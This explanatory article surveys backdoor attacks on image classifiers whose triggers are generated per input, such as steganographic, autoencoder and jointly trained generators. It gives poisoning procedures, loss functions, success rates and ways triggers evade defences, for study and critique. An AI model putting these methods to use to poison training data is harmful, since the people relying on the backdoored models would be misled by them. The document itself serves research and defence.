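# Backdoor attacks with natural-looking triggers generated for each input

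## What is an input-specific backdoor trigger?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally except on inputs altered in a particular way. The alteration is called the trigger. The model gives any input with the trigger a label the attacker chose in advance, the target label, regardless of what the picture shows. In image classification, the trigger was at first a fixed mark, such as a small square in one corner of every altered picture. Since 2020, researchers have also built attacks in which a trained network, the trigger generator, computes a new trigger for each image, often one that leaves the picture looking like an ordinary photograph. These triggers are called input-specific because their pixel changes differ from image to image. Papers also call them sample-specific, input-aware or dynamic.

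### A backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the original and altered pictures together, without changing its architecture.

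The backdoored network classified ordinary pictures almost as accurately as the same network trained on clean data, averaging 89.3% against 90.0%. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Replacing the square with a picture of a bomb or a flower raised this to 94.2% and 93.7%, respectively. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which shows that the trigger can still work when photographed, although this was only one photograph of one sign.

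A buyer who tests such a network on held-out pictures will not notice the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the yellow square that triggers it. An adversarial example is a small change to an input that makes an honestly trained model err, so the attacker has to find a weakness the model already has. A backdoor attacker instead picks the trigger first and gets the model to learn it.

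The same procedure can be written in a few symbols. Let x be an image, y its correct label, y_t the target label, and G the function that takes a clean image and returns it with a trigger. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, describe the poisoned training set D_p as the union of two parts:

D_p = D_m ∪ D_b, where D_m = {(G(x), y_t)}

D_m holds the altered images, each paired with the target label, and D_b holds the remaining images with their correct labels. The victim trains the model f on D_p in the usual way, lowering its average error over all the pairs. This procedure treats altered and clean pairs alike. Since the altered images have little in common except the trigger, training can easily reduce the error on them by linking the trigger to the target label. The resulting backdoored classifier is the victim model.

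Nearly every result in this field comes down to three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, |D_m| / |D_train|, so 20 altered pictures in a set of 1,000 make a rate of 2%. The other two describe the finished model, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, write them as probabilities over test images:

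Clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

Attack success rate = Pr[f(G(x)) = y_t]

Attack success rate and clean accuracy need to be read together. If the target class is a speed-limit sign, a broken model that gives every image that label has an attack success rate of 100%, but its low clean accuracy shows that it is broken. Including test images that already belong to the target class also inflates the attack success rate, because a model without a backdoor would give them that label too.

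The poisoning rate can be very small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model by adding around 50 altered images to roughly 600,000 clean ones. The altered images made up less than 0.01% of the data, and the attack's success rate was above 90%. The trigger was the same pair of glasses on every face. Triggers that change from image to image are harder to learn, and experiments on them tend to use higher poisoning rates. Li and colleagues altered 10% of the training images in their main tests, though 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%.

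### What the attacker controls

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and can access. Most work on input-specific triggers uses one of two threat models, and results under one often do not hold under the other.

In the weaker setting, the attacker can only alter training data, while someone else chooses the network and the training procedure and runs the training. Chen and colleagues describe a strict version, in which the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few images, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. Li and colleagues give the attacker slightly more access, allowing changes to images in the training set itself, but the attacker still knows nothing about the training loss, the schedule or the model's structure. Once the model is in use,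 the attacker can only send it images.

In the stronger threat model, the attacker also controls training. In *BadNets*, which uses this setting, a user either sends a network description to an outside company, which returns trained weights, or downloads a trained model from a public repository. The attacker may add data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand, but the model must have the architecture the user requested and pass the user's accuracy check. Nguyen and Tran (2020) assume the same total control in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and use it to train the trigger generator and the victim model together.

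The defender's options also depend on whether the attacker supplies poisoned data or a finished model. A user who trains on poisoned data can look at the altered images, so the trigger has to go unnoticed both in the training set and when the attacker later uses it. A user who receives a finished model never sees the poisoned images and so can't take the most obvious precaution, which is to inspect the training data. Nguyen and Tran therefore leave defences that rely on such inspection out of their tests.

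### From one patch to a trigger for every image

The yellow square is a patch trigger. With m for a mask that marks where the patch goes and p for the pattern inside it, the altered image is

x′ = x · (1 − m) + p · m

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where m is 0 the image stays as it was. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the patch.

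Chen and colleagues made the trigger less visible by blending it into the whole image. Their formula is x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x, where k is a second picture (they tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise) and α sets how strongly it shows through. This is the patch formula with the mask set to the same low value everywhere. The lower α is, the harder the pattern is to see and the less often the attack works. A blended pattern is a pervasive trigger, one that changes nearly the whole image. It is still a fixed trigger, because the same pattern is added to every picture.

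In 2020, Nguyen and Tran made the trigger a function of the image, t = g(x), where g is a trained network. Li and colleagues did something similar for an attacker who can only alter data, using a network from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures.

Input-specific triggers broke an assumption behind most defences of the time, that one trigger works on every image. Under that assumption, a defender can search for a single pattern that pushes many clean images into one class, or cut a suspicious region out of one image and see whether it has the same effect on others. If each image has its own trigger, there may be no such pattern to find. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still report that many classical tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input.

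### Different triggers can still be interchangeable

Li and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Write T(G(x)) for the trigger contained in the altered image G(x). An attack is sample-specific if and only if, for any two different images x_i and x_j,

T(G(x_i)) ≠ T(G(x_j))

Different images carry different triggers. The blended attack fails this condition, because T(G(x)) is the same pattern t for every x.

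T has to mean the pattern the attacker put in, not the difference between the altered and original images. If an attacker blends one cartoon k into two photographs, that difference is α · (k − x), which varies with the photograph x even though the cartoon is the same. The condition also sets no minimum difference between triggers, so two that differ by one grey level in one pixel satisfy it.

A trigger is exclusive if it works on the image it was generated for but not on other images. Defenders want to know whether triggers have this property, which is stronger than being different for each image. Suppose a generator adds the same faint stripe c to every picture, plus some speckle d_i that is unique to picture i. Every trigger c + d_i is different, so the definition of input-specific holds. But the altered training images share only the stripe, so the victim model will most likely learn the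 stripe and ignore the speckle. Any trigger then works on any picture. Exclusive triggers, however, must be different, because if two images had the same working trigger, each one's trigger would work on the other.

Nobody can establish exclusivity by looking at the triggers alone, because it depends on what the victim model has learned to respond to. The only way to find out is to put triggers on the wrong images and query the model. Chen and colleagues ran a related check in 2017, in which they tried a wrong pattern on the model and wanted a success rate of 0%. Their check tests whether the model confuses the attacker's pattern with some other one, while a test of exclusivity must show whether the attacker's own triggers are interchangeable.

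Nguyen and Tran built the stronger property into their definition. They require the triggers for two images to differ by at least some fixed fraction of the difference between the images, which rules out the one-pixel case. They also require that an image x_i with the trigger of another image x_j keeps its correct label:

f(B(x_i, g(x_j))) = y_i for all i ≠ j

where B(x, t) is image x with trigger t inserted.

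Li and colleagues tested their attack by adding to each test image a trigger generated from another image chosen at random. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on photographs of objects from ImageNet but hardly changed on celebrity faces from MS-Celeb-1M. They tentatively suggest that faces resemble one another, so what the model learns about the trigger on one face generalises to the rest. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, ran the same kind of test on their own attack, in which the attacker draws coloured marks on an image and then uses a network to remove them until only traces remain. Of the three kinds of marks they tried, the table gives the one that follows the edges in the picture, which had the highest rate of reuse on both datasets.

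| Attack | Images | Success with the image's own trigger | Success with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| Li and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.83% | 0.24% |
| Wang and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M | 99.98% | 1.52% |

On faces, the attack of Li and colleagues meets their own definition but behaves almost like an attack with a fixed trigger. A defender who extracted the trigger from one altered face could reuse it on nearly any other. The two rows for faces are not perfectly comparable, since Wang and colleagues used a different selection of people and a different victim network (VGG-16 instead of Li and colleagues' ResNet-18). But these differences alone probably don't explain the gap between 98.1% and 1.52%.

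Nguyen and Tran instead report the share of images that keep the correct label despite carrying a foreign trigger. It was 96.80% on traffic signs and 88.16% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.65%, so foreign triggers lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points. That drop does not measure how many of the extra errors were images assigned the target label, and it is not comparable with the percentages in the table.

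### Encoders, decoders and feature maps

Most trigger generators consist of an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a decoder, which turns features back into an image. Features are numbers that describe what is in the image. Image encoders usually produce them as feature maps. A feature map is a grid of values showing where in the image a network layer detects one feature, such as a vertical edge or a certain texture. Each layer produces many maps, and deeper encoder layers produce smaller ones. In Nguyen and Tran's generator for small colour images, the encoder shrinks the grid in three steps while the number of maps grows from 32 to 128. The decoder then enlarges, or upsamples, the grid in three steps.

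An autoencoder is a network that encodes an image and then decodes it. The decoded image always differs slightly from the original, and this difference is called the reconstruction error. How much the error matters depends on what the generator outputs. Nguyen and Tran's decoder produces only a pattern, which they then combine with the original image. Wang and colleagues' generator outputs the whole image, so the reconstruction error is spread over every pixel.

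A third arrangement adds a layer between the encoder and the decoder to change the features. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this, so a decoded image of a fish might have a different colour tone but still show the same fish. They built it for defence, to produce pervasive triggers that a model can then learn to resist.

Terminology varies across papers. Li and colleagues use "encoder" for a complete trigger generator, which takes an image and a short text string and returns a finished image. Their decoder recovers the string from that image and does not help make the trigger.

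### Measuring how much an image has changed

Researchers usually support the claim that a trigger is invisible with one or more of four measures that compare the altered image with the original.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the simplest. Take the difference at each pixel, square it, and average over the image. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher is better:

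PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If the MSE is 250, its square root is 15.8, so the typical error is about 16 grey levels out of 255. Dividing 255² by 250 gives about 260, and multiplying the base-10 logarithm of 260 by 10 gives a PSNR of 24.15 dB. Lossy image compression usually has a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB, so this is a fairly large error.

It is also a realistic one. On ImageNet the three versions of the attack by Wang and colleagues have MSE values from 233 to 264 and PSNR values from 24.5 to 25.1 dB. (Their PSNR figures sit slightly above what the formula gives for the average MSE, probably because they computed PSNR for each image and averaged afterwards.)

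Both measures ignore where the error is. An MSE of 250 can mean that every pixel is off by 16 levels, which might look like a slight haze, or that 1% of the pixels are off by 158 levels, which is a glaring spot. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is designed to be closer to what people see. It slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark inside it, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their features, with lower values for more similar images. Li and colleagues include LPIPS among the terms they train their generator to keep small. Tao and colleagues similarly use the mean squared error between the features that an ImageNet encoder computes for the two images.

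The measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues compared their triggers with a *BadNets* patch on ImageNet. The patch had an MSE of 269, close to their own figures, and an SSIM of 0.98, far better than their 0.73 to 0.74. The patch scores well because it touches only 1% of the pixels, even though a person would spot it first. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between PSNR and visibility. In their tests, a faintly blended patch scored 45.8 dB and their own trigger 27.2 dB, yet they judged the blended patch quite obvious, particularly on dark backgrounds, and their own images natural-looking.

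## How can an autoencoder create triggers before the victim model is trained?

An attacker who can only alter training data has to finish the trigger generator before the victim model exists, so they can't train the generator on the victim's errors. They train it on another task whose output looks like the original picture with a small change, then use it to poison part of a training set. Published designs have used at least three such tasks: hiding a message in a picture, cleaning up a picture that the attacker has marked, and rebuilding a picture from features that the attacker has altered.

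All three designs plant backdoors that work nearly every time, but it is less clear why. In each design, the generator probably leaves its own mark on every picture it produces, and the victim model may be learning that mark instead of the change the attacker intended.

### Hiding a string in the picture

Li and colleagues borrowed their generator from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which hides an invisible web link in a printed photograph for a phone camera to read. *StegaStamp* trains two networks together. The encoder hides a 100-bit message in a picture, and the decoder recovers the bits from the resulting picture.

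A small layer first turns the 100 bits into a 50 × 50 grid and enlarges it to the size of the picture. The encoder then receives the picture and the enlarged message together. It is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to small feature maps and enlarges them again, with shortcuts (called skip connections) that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. It outputs a residual, which is a faint pattern of pixel changes to add to the original. With x for the picture, s for the string and R for the encoder, the finished picture is

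G(x) = x + R(x, s)

Training lowers a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

L_R is the squared size of the residual, and L_P is the LPIPS distance between the encoded picture and the original. L_C comes from a critic, a third network trained to distinguish encoded pictures from untouched ones. Minimising these three losses makes the residual harder to notice. L_M measures the decoder's error in recovering the message, and it keeps the residual from shrinking to zero.

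Li and colleagues used the same four losses but trained the networks on the clean version of the dataset they were about to poison. This took a little over seven and a half hours for ImageNet. They then chose one string to represent the target label and used the encoder to embed it in every picture they wanted to poison. The string can be the label's name, its index number or a random character. The victim never receives the decoder, so the victim model is trained only on pictures and labels, and isn't explicitly trained to decode the string.

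The residual varies between poisoned pictures even though the string is the same, because R also takes the picture as input. A pattern that disappears in grass or brickwork may stand out against a clear sky, so the encoder can lower L_P and L_C by putting its changes where they are harder to see. The decoder also has to separate the string from the picture's own light and dark areas, so fitting the pattern to the picture probably helps with this too.

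The objective does not require two residuals to differ by any particular amount, though. It does require a single decoder to read the same string out of every picture, so the residuals must share something that the decoder can recognise. A victim model could learn to recognise it too. This may be part of the reason, besides the resemblance between faces, why the face triggers of Li and colleagues were almost interchangeable. On ImageNet, most triggers failed when moved to a different picture, so whatever the residuals share was usually either not enough by itself or lost in the move.

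### Marking the picture, then cleaning it

Wang and colleagues start with an obvious change to the picture. They blend in random noise, or use standard algorithms to find its corner points or edges and paint them dark red. Then they pass the marked picture through a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to repair damaged pictures from pairs of damaged and undamaged copies. Here, the damage is the attacker's mark. If I(x) is the marked picture and E is the autoencoder, the poisoned picture is E(I(x)). The autoencoder removes most of the red paint, and what remains serves as the trigger.

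The autoencoder trains on pairs (I(x), x), using pictures from outside the victim's training set. The text of the preprint asks for the repaired picture to be as close as possible to the original, which as a formula is

L = (1/m) · Σ (E(I(x_i)) − x_i)²

where m is the number of terms in the average. The printed formula, however, compares I(x) with x and leaves E out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) print the same formula in an earlier version of the preprint, which has a mostly different list of authors. Taken literally, the formula would measure how much the attacker's marks changed the picture. Adjusting the autoencoder's weights can't change that number, so there would be nothing to train. It is almost certainly a misprint.

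An autoencoder that reduced the corrected loss to zero would return x exactly, so the "poisoned" picture would be an ordinary picture with the wrong label and no trigger. The attack therefore depends on the autoencoder reconstructing x imperfectly. In Li and colleagues' design, the message loss forces a trigger to survive. Wang and colleagues have no such term, so their trigger is whatever the autoencoder fails to remove. They describe this remainder as part of the injected feature, too faint for people to notice but clear enough for a classifier to learn.

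Training the autoencoder took less than three minutes, and it produces a poisoned picture in at most 26 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the steganographic encoder. Hardware and image sizes may account for some of this difference.

### Changing the features and rebuilding the picture

The third design, from *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024; a different Chen from the first author of the 2017 blending attack), requires more knowledge than the other two. The attacker must know the victim model's architecture, though not its training settings, and needs a trained classifier with that architecture as a surrogate for the victim, which hasn't been trained yet.

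The clean picture first goes through the surrogate. Early layers produce low-level maps of features such as edges, colours and textures, and later layers produce high-level maps that respond to objects and scenes. Chen alters only the last high-level layer, reasoning that changes to low-level features would visibly alter the picture.

The alteration uses channel attention, a standard way of scoring how important each feature map, or channel, is. It averages every map down to one number and passes these numbers through two small layers, with a softmax at the end that turns them into scores. Each map is then multiplied by its score:

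M′ = M ⊗ Score

M is the stack of original maps and M′ is the reweighted stack, which Chen treats as the trigger. The stated aim is to strengthen strong features and weaken weak ones. The printed formula for the score reverses the order of operations, putting the softmax first and the averaging last. Softmax scores add up to 1, so the average score across the decoder's 512 input channels is about 0.002. Unless the code rescales the scores, every channel gets weaker, with strong channels reduced less than weak ones.

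A U-Net then builds a picture from the reweighted maps, with skip connections supplying the untouched low-level maps. Chen calls this network an encoder, but its job is to decode. Its loss has two parts:

L = λ₁ · Σ ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² + λ₂ · Σ ‖t_i − t̂_i‖²

The first part of the loss, the image loss, compares the clean picture x with the rebuilt picture x̂. For the second part, the feature loss, the surrogate processes x̂, and the resulting high-level maps t̂ are compared with the reweighted maps t. A decoder that copied x would have an image loss of zero but a high feature loss, because x still has its original features. As with the hidden message, one term keeps the picture close to the original and the other keeps the trigger in it.

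This loss does not include the target label. Pictures of ships and frogs go through the same reweighting rule, and the victim model learns to associate the trigger with the target label only when it trains on the relabelled pictures.

### How often the backdoors work

The table gives results at a poisoning rate of 10%. The last column shows the accuracy of the same network trained without poisoned data. The ranges for Wang and colleagues' attack cover noise, corners and edges.

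| Attack | Images | Victim model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | VGG-16 | 98.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Li and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 people | ResNet-18 | 100% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| Li and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M, 100 people | VGG-16 | 100% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
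| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 99.83–99.87% | 85.78–85.94% | 86.26% |
| Wang and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M, 155 people | VGG-16 | 99.94–99.98% | 98.08–98.14% | 98.30% |
| Chen | CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.9% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Chen | German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Chen | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.8% | 87.6% | 89.4% |

At best, these attacks succeed slightly more often than a plain patch. Chen claims a higher success rate than common backdoor attacks, but in the same experiments the *BadNets* patch reached 100%, 100% and 99.9%. The patch already works almost every time, so the benefit of a generator is that it disguises the trigger. Chen's attack also reduced clean accuracy the most, by 1.8 points on ImageNet, while the other two designs lost less than half a point.

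Differences are easier to see when the attacker poisons fewer pictures. At a rate of 5%, Wang and colleagues' attack still succeeded more than 99.6% of the time on both datasets. At 1%, or about 1,000 pictures out of 100,000, success on ImageNet fell to 93.7% with noise, 95.1% with corners and 94.6% with edges, but it stayed above 99.5% on faces. Chen reports success above 97% once the rate exceeds 3%. These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the attacks, but they show that none of the three attacks needs a rate as high as 10%.

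The choice of target label seems to matter little. Li and colleagues tried three other labels, and the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time for each on both datasets.

These rates may be lower for pictures that are compressed before they reach the model. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) warns that designers of invisible triggers, including Li and colleagues, have overlooked compression, which removes fine detail and can severely weaken an attack. The steganographic encoder may be less vulnerable than the others, because Tancik and colleagues simulated JPEG compression, blur and camera noise between encoder and decoder during training. Their decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly from 1,890 photographs of printed or displayed pictures, but a classifier that has learned the trigger from poisoned pictures might be more fragile than that decoder.

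### Does the classifier learn the hidden feature or the autoencoder's mark?

An autoencoder leaves its reconstruction error in a picture even if the attacker hid nothing there. For the attack of Wang and colleagues, the total change splits neatly into two parts:

E(I(x)) − x = [E(I(x)) − E(x)] + [E(x) − x]

The first bracket is what remains of the noise or the red paint. The second is the reconstruction error on an unmarked picture. The poisoned training pictures contain both and the clean ones contain neither, so the victim model can reduce its error by learning either one. We can't tell which it learned from a high attack success rate alone.

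Research on detecting AI-generated pictures shows that a classifier can learn to recognize the traces a decoder leaves in images. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan and colleagues (2024) passed real photographs through an image generator's autoencoder, without running the generator itself, and trained a classifier to tell the results from the originals. They expected pictures generated from scratch to have similar flaws because they go through the same decoder. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the work and found no visible difference in content between photographs and their reconstructions. But the reconstructions had picked up the generator's high-frequency features (patterns that change over a few pixels), which differed from one autoencoder to another. If a classifier can detect traces this faint, a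 cruder autoencoder that trains in three minutes could well leave traces strong enough to serve as a backdoor trigger.

Wang and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. The finished pictures differ from the originals by nearly the same amount with all three features, even though blended noise covers the whole picture and red corner points affect only small spots. At 10% poisoning, the success rates on ImageNet are also within 0.04 points of each other. A reconstruction error common to all three features would explain both similarities.

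The victim could have learned a general mark of the autoencoder even though triggers rarely worked on other images in the exclusivity test. When Wang and colleagues added a trigger from another image, success was between 0.08% and 1.52% across the three features and two datasets. The natural way to extract a trigger is to subtract the original picture from the finished one. If they did this, much of the trigger may be fine detail that the autoencoder lost, with the sign reversed. Adding it to a second picture would put faint outlines of the first on top and leave the second picture's own detail intact. The result would not look like the autoencoder's output, so a victim that had learned to spot that output probably wouldn't respond.

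The results for the noise version are particularly hard to explain if the victim learned the injected feature. Unlike edges and corners, random noise does not depend on the picture, so what remains of it should transfer fairly well to another picture. Yet triggers made for other pictures succeeded only 0.21% of the time on ImageNet and 0.54% on faces. This evidence is only suggestive, because the autoencoder may leave different traces of the noise in each picture.

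A simple control would give a much better answer. The experimenter passes unmarked test pictures through the autoencoder and counts how many of the results, E(x), the victim model assigns to the target label. A share close to 99.8% would mean that the autoencoder's mark is enough without the red paint, while a share close to zero would mean that the attack depends on what remains of the feature. However, this autoencoder has trained only on marked pictures and might alter unmarked ones a little differently. A second experiment would avoid this problem by adding some E(x) pictures to the training set with their correct labels. The mark would then no longer predict the target label, so any remaining success would have to come from the injected feature.

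Wang and colleagues report neither experiment in their preprint. The abstract of the journal version (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025, in *IsBad*) repeats the 99.8% success rate and lists two more defences that the attack evades, but mentions no such control.

### The same question for the other two designs

For the hidden string, the equivalent control is to encode a blank or different string and check whether the backdoor still activates. Li and colleagues state that the victim model learns a mapping from the string to the target label, and *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes the attack the same way. But Li and colleagues report no test with another string. All the poisoned pictures for a given target label contained the same string, and none of the clean pictures had been through the encoder, so the string and the encoder's mark always appeared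 together.

Two other results give limited evidence about what the victim learns to detect. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 images of random noise through the encoder, and the victim models gave the target label to at least 99.9% of them. The victim must therefore be responding to something the encoder adds to any image, unless it also gives that label to unencoded noise, which a further test would reveal. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which adapts the design to attack networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, lets the string contain anything as long as the encoded information is consistent. This would fit a victim that ignores the message, but also one that has learned to recognise a single constant message without reading it.

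Networks that hide data in pictures leave detectable marks. In *Your Secrets Are Showing*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 11 networks that hide one picture inside another and found that most mainly change the middle and high frequencies. A decoder trained with one of these networks could partly reveal pictures hidden by the others. They also cite earlier work in which 50 pairs of original and altered pictures were enough to train a detector for a given network. The victim model of Li and colleagues had about 10,000 poisoned pictures to learn from. However, a whole picture contains far more data than a short string, so the marks in the picture-hiding experiments are probably stronger.

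An older result, from *HiDDeN* (2018), is less encouraging for detectors. One trained on the output of five copies of a hiding network scored 50% on a sixth copy, no better than guessing. The copies differed only in their random starting values, so a mark may be specific to one trained network. This would not be a problem for a backdoor attacker, who uses the same copy to poison the training data and to attack the finished model.

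An attack with several target labels would be more informative than one with a single label. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes a generator that takes a picture and a code for the attacker's chosen class, which can be one of up to 200. A mark that is the same on every output can't indicate which class was chosen, so when such an attack works, the victim's prediction must depend on something that varies with the code. Giving the steganographic encoder a different string for each of two target labels, and training one victim on both, would similarly test whether the victim's prediction depends on the string.

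For the semantic-feature attack, the control would be to decode the original high-level maps instead of the reweighted ones. Chen reports neither this control nor a version of the attack without channel attention. Unlike Wang and colleagues' loss, the feature loss pushes the decoder to make the intended change, but the U-Net may still leave a mark that is easier for the victim model to learn than that change.

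If a victim model has learned the traces that the autoencoder leaves in pictures, the backdoor is broader than the attacker described. A harmless picture processed with the same autoencoder could trigger it, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this because the test pictures have never been through the autoencoder. The defender could also look for these traces rather than the injected feature, since they might be present whichever feature the attacker chose.

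## What does an attacker gain by controlling the training as well?

An attacker who controls the training as well as the data can use the victim model's errors to improve the trigger generator, and can inspect the trained model to see what it learned. Poisoned data alone already produces backdoors that work nearly every time, so the extra control can do little to raise success rates. Researchers have instead used it to make each trigger work only on the input it was generated for, to make triggers much fainter, and to hide their effect inside the network.

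Their attacks all extend the same objective. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error that is small when the model f gives the label y a high probability. For a clean image x with correct label y, a trigger generator G and a target label y_t, training lowers

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(G(x)), y_t)

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second plants the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can add further terms and adjust G and f together.

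### Teaching the classifier to ignore other images' triggers

In the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor, Nguyen and Tran train the generator and the classifier jointly. For each training image x they draw a second image x′ and then pick one of three losses at random:

- Attack mode: ℓ(f(B(x, g(x))), y_t)
- Cross-trigger mode: ℓ(f(B(x, g(x′))), y)
- Clean mode: ℓ(f(x), y)

Cross-trigger mode inserts the trigger generated for one image into a different image, which keeps its correct label. A classifier that gave the target label to every image with a trigger would do badly in this mode, so the classifier being trained has to learn whether a trigger was generated for the image it appears in.

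The generator has a further term to minimise, the diversity loss:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two triggers are half as far apart as their images, the loss is 2. The loss grows without limit as the triggers become more alike, which pushes the generator away from producing the same pattern for every image.

Nguyen and Tran removed each part in turn on CIFAR-10. Removing cross-trigger mode did not hurt the backdoor or the clean accuracy, but accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%. A ten-class model gets that score by giving every image the target label. The diversity loss was still in place, so varied triggers alone did not make each trigger work only on its own image.

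Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then received identical pictures with different labels from attack mode and cross-trigger mode, and training failed, with all accuracies staying at 10%. The conflicting labels explain the failure on triggered images, but it is less clear why accuracy on clean images also collapsed, since their labels were consistent. Training two networks jointly may have become unstable. With both the diversity loss and cross-trigger mode removed, training worked again but produced an ordinary fixed trigger.

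Exclusivity also depends on how often training uses cross-trigger mode. When Nguyen and Tran raised the probability of that mode from 2.5% to 50%, accuracy on images with triggers generated for other images rose from 80% to 93%.

Papers that propose these attacks emphasise that the classifier recognises triggers it has never seen, because each test image gets a new one. *Lilith* (2026), a study of how backdoors respond to unfamiliar triggers, points out that these attacks expose the classifier to diverse triggers during training. The test triggers come from the same generator as the training triggers, so the high success rate doesn't show how the classifier would respond to other kinds of trigger.

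The triggers are visible. The objective has no term comparing the altered image with the original, and Nguyen and Tran call the patterns "unnatural" and leave making them imperceptible to future work. A trigger can therefore be input-specific, and even exclusive, without looking natural.

### Fitting the classifier to a very faint trigger

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, limit how far the generator can change any pixel. The altered image is

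G(x) = x + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ ε at every pixel

They train the generator and the classifier by solving one optimisation problem inside another. With sums over the training images, the classifier solves the outer problem:

min over f: Σ [α · ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ℓ(f(G*(x)), y_t)]

The generator G* in this formula is the solution to the inner problem:

G* = argmin over G: Σ ℓ(f(G(x)), y_t), within the limit ε

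The inner problem is to find the generator that most reliably makes a fixed classifier output the target label. The outer problem is to find a classifier that is accurate on clean images but outputs the target label on images altered by the best generator for that classifier. The weights α and β set the balance between these two goals. The problems are nested because changing the classifier changes which generator is best.

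A very small change can be enough because its effects add up across the image. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score for a class is a weighted sum of the values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker moves each one by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.005 × 3,072, or about 15, times the average size of a weight.

Adversarial examples exploit the same arithmetic against a model that the attacker can't change. In *LIRA* the attacker also sets the weights, so training can make the classifier more sensitive to the exact changes the generator makes. An attack that builds its generator before the victim model can't rely on this, so its trigger must be distinctive enough for an unfamiliar network to learn from the poisoned images alone.

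Doan and colleagues estimate the resulting changes at between 1/1000 and 1/200 of the input. Their main experiments used 1/200 as the limit, and they found that performance did not differ significantly for limits from 0.001 to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 1/200 is about 1.3 of the 255 grey levels, and 1/1000 is about a quarter of a level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the picture would round a quarter-level change away. An attacker who has to send the model a saved file probably can't use the faintest triggers in this range.

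Solving the inner problem after every small change to the classifier would take far too long, so Doan and colleagues update the two networks alternately. This resembles the training of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a critic are trained against each other, and it can stall in the same way. For instance, if the attack loss drops to zero early, the classifier may improve only slowly on clean images. They therefore keep the generator that supplies the poisoned images fixed for a while, train a copy of it against the changing classifier, and then replace it with the copy. In a second stage, they freeze the generator permanently and train only the classifier, which on most datasets needs many more passes through the data to reach full accuracy.

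*LIRA* has no counterpart to cross-trigger mode. Its triggers vary from image to image, but nothing in the objective makes them exclusive.

### Keeping hidden features close to those of clean images

A change that is invisible in the picture can still produce unusual values inside the network, and many defences look for these. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adds a hidden-layer loss that discourages them. Unlike the other attacks here, *DEFEAT* is not input-specific, because it adds the same pattern φ to every image. But the loss doesn't depend on using a single pattern, so an attacker could combine it with a trigger generator.

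The researchers start from a classifier trained on clean data. To several of its later layers they attach small auxiliary classifiers, each of which averages every feature map to one number and predicts the image's class from these numbers. They train the auxiliary classifiers on clean images and then freeze them. While planting the backdoor, they add this loss to the attack term:

L_hidden = mean of Σ λ_l · |h_l(z_l(x)) − h_l(z_l(x + φ))|

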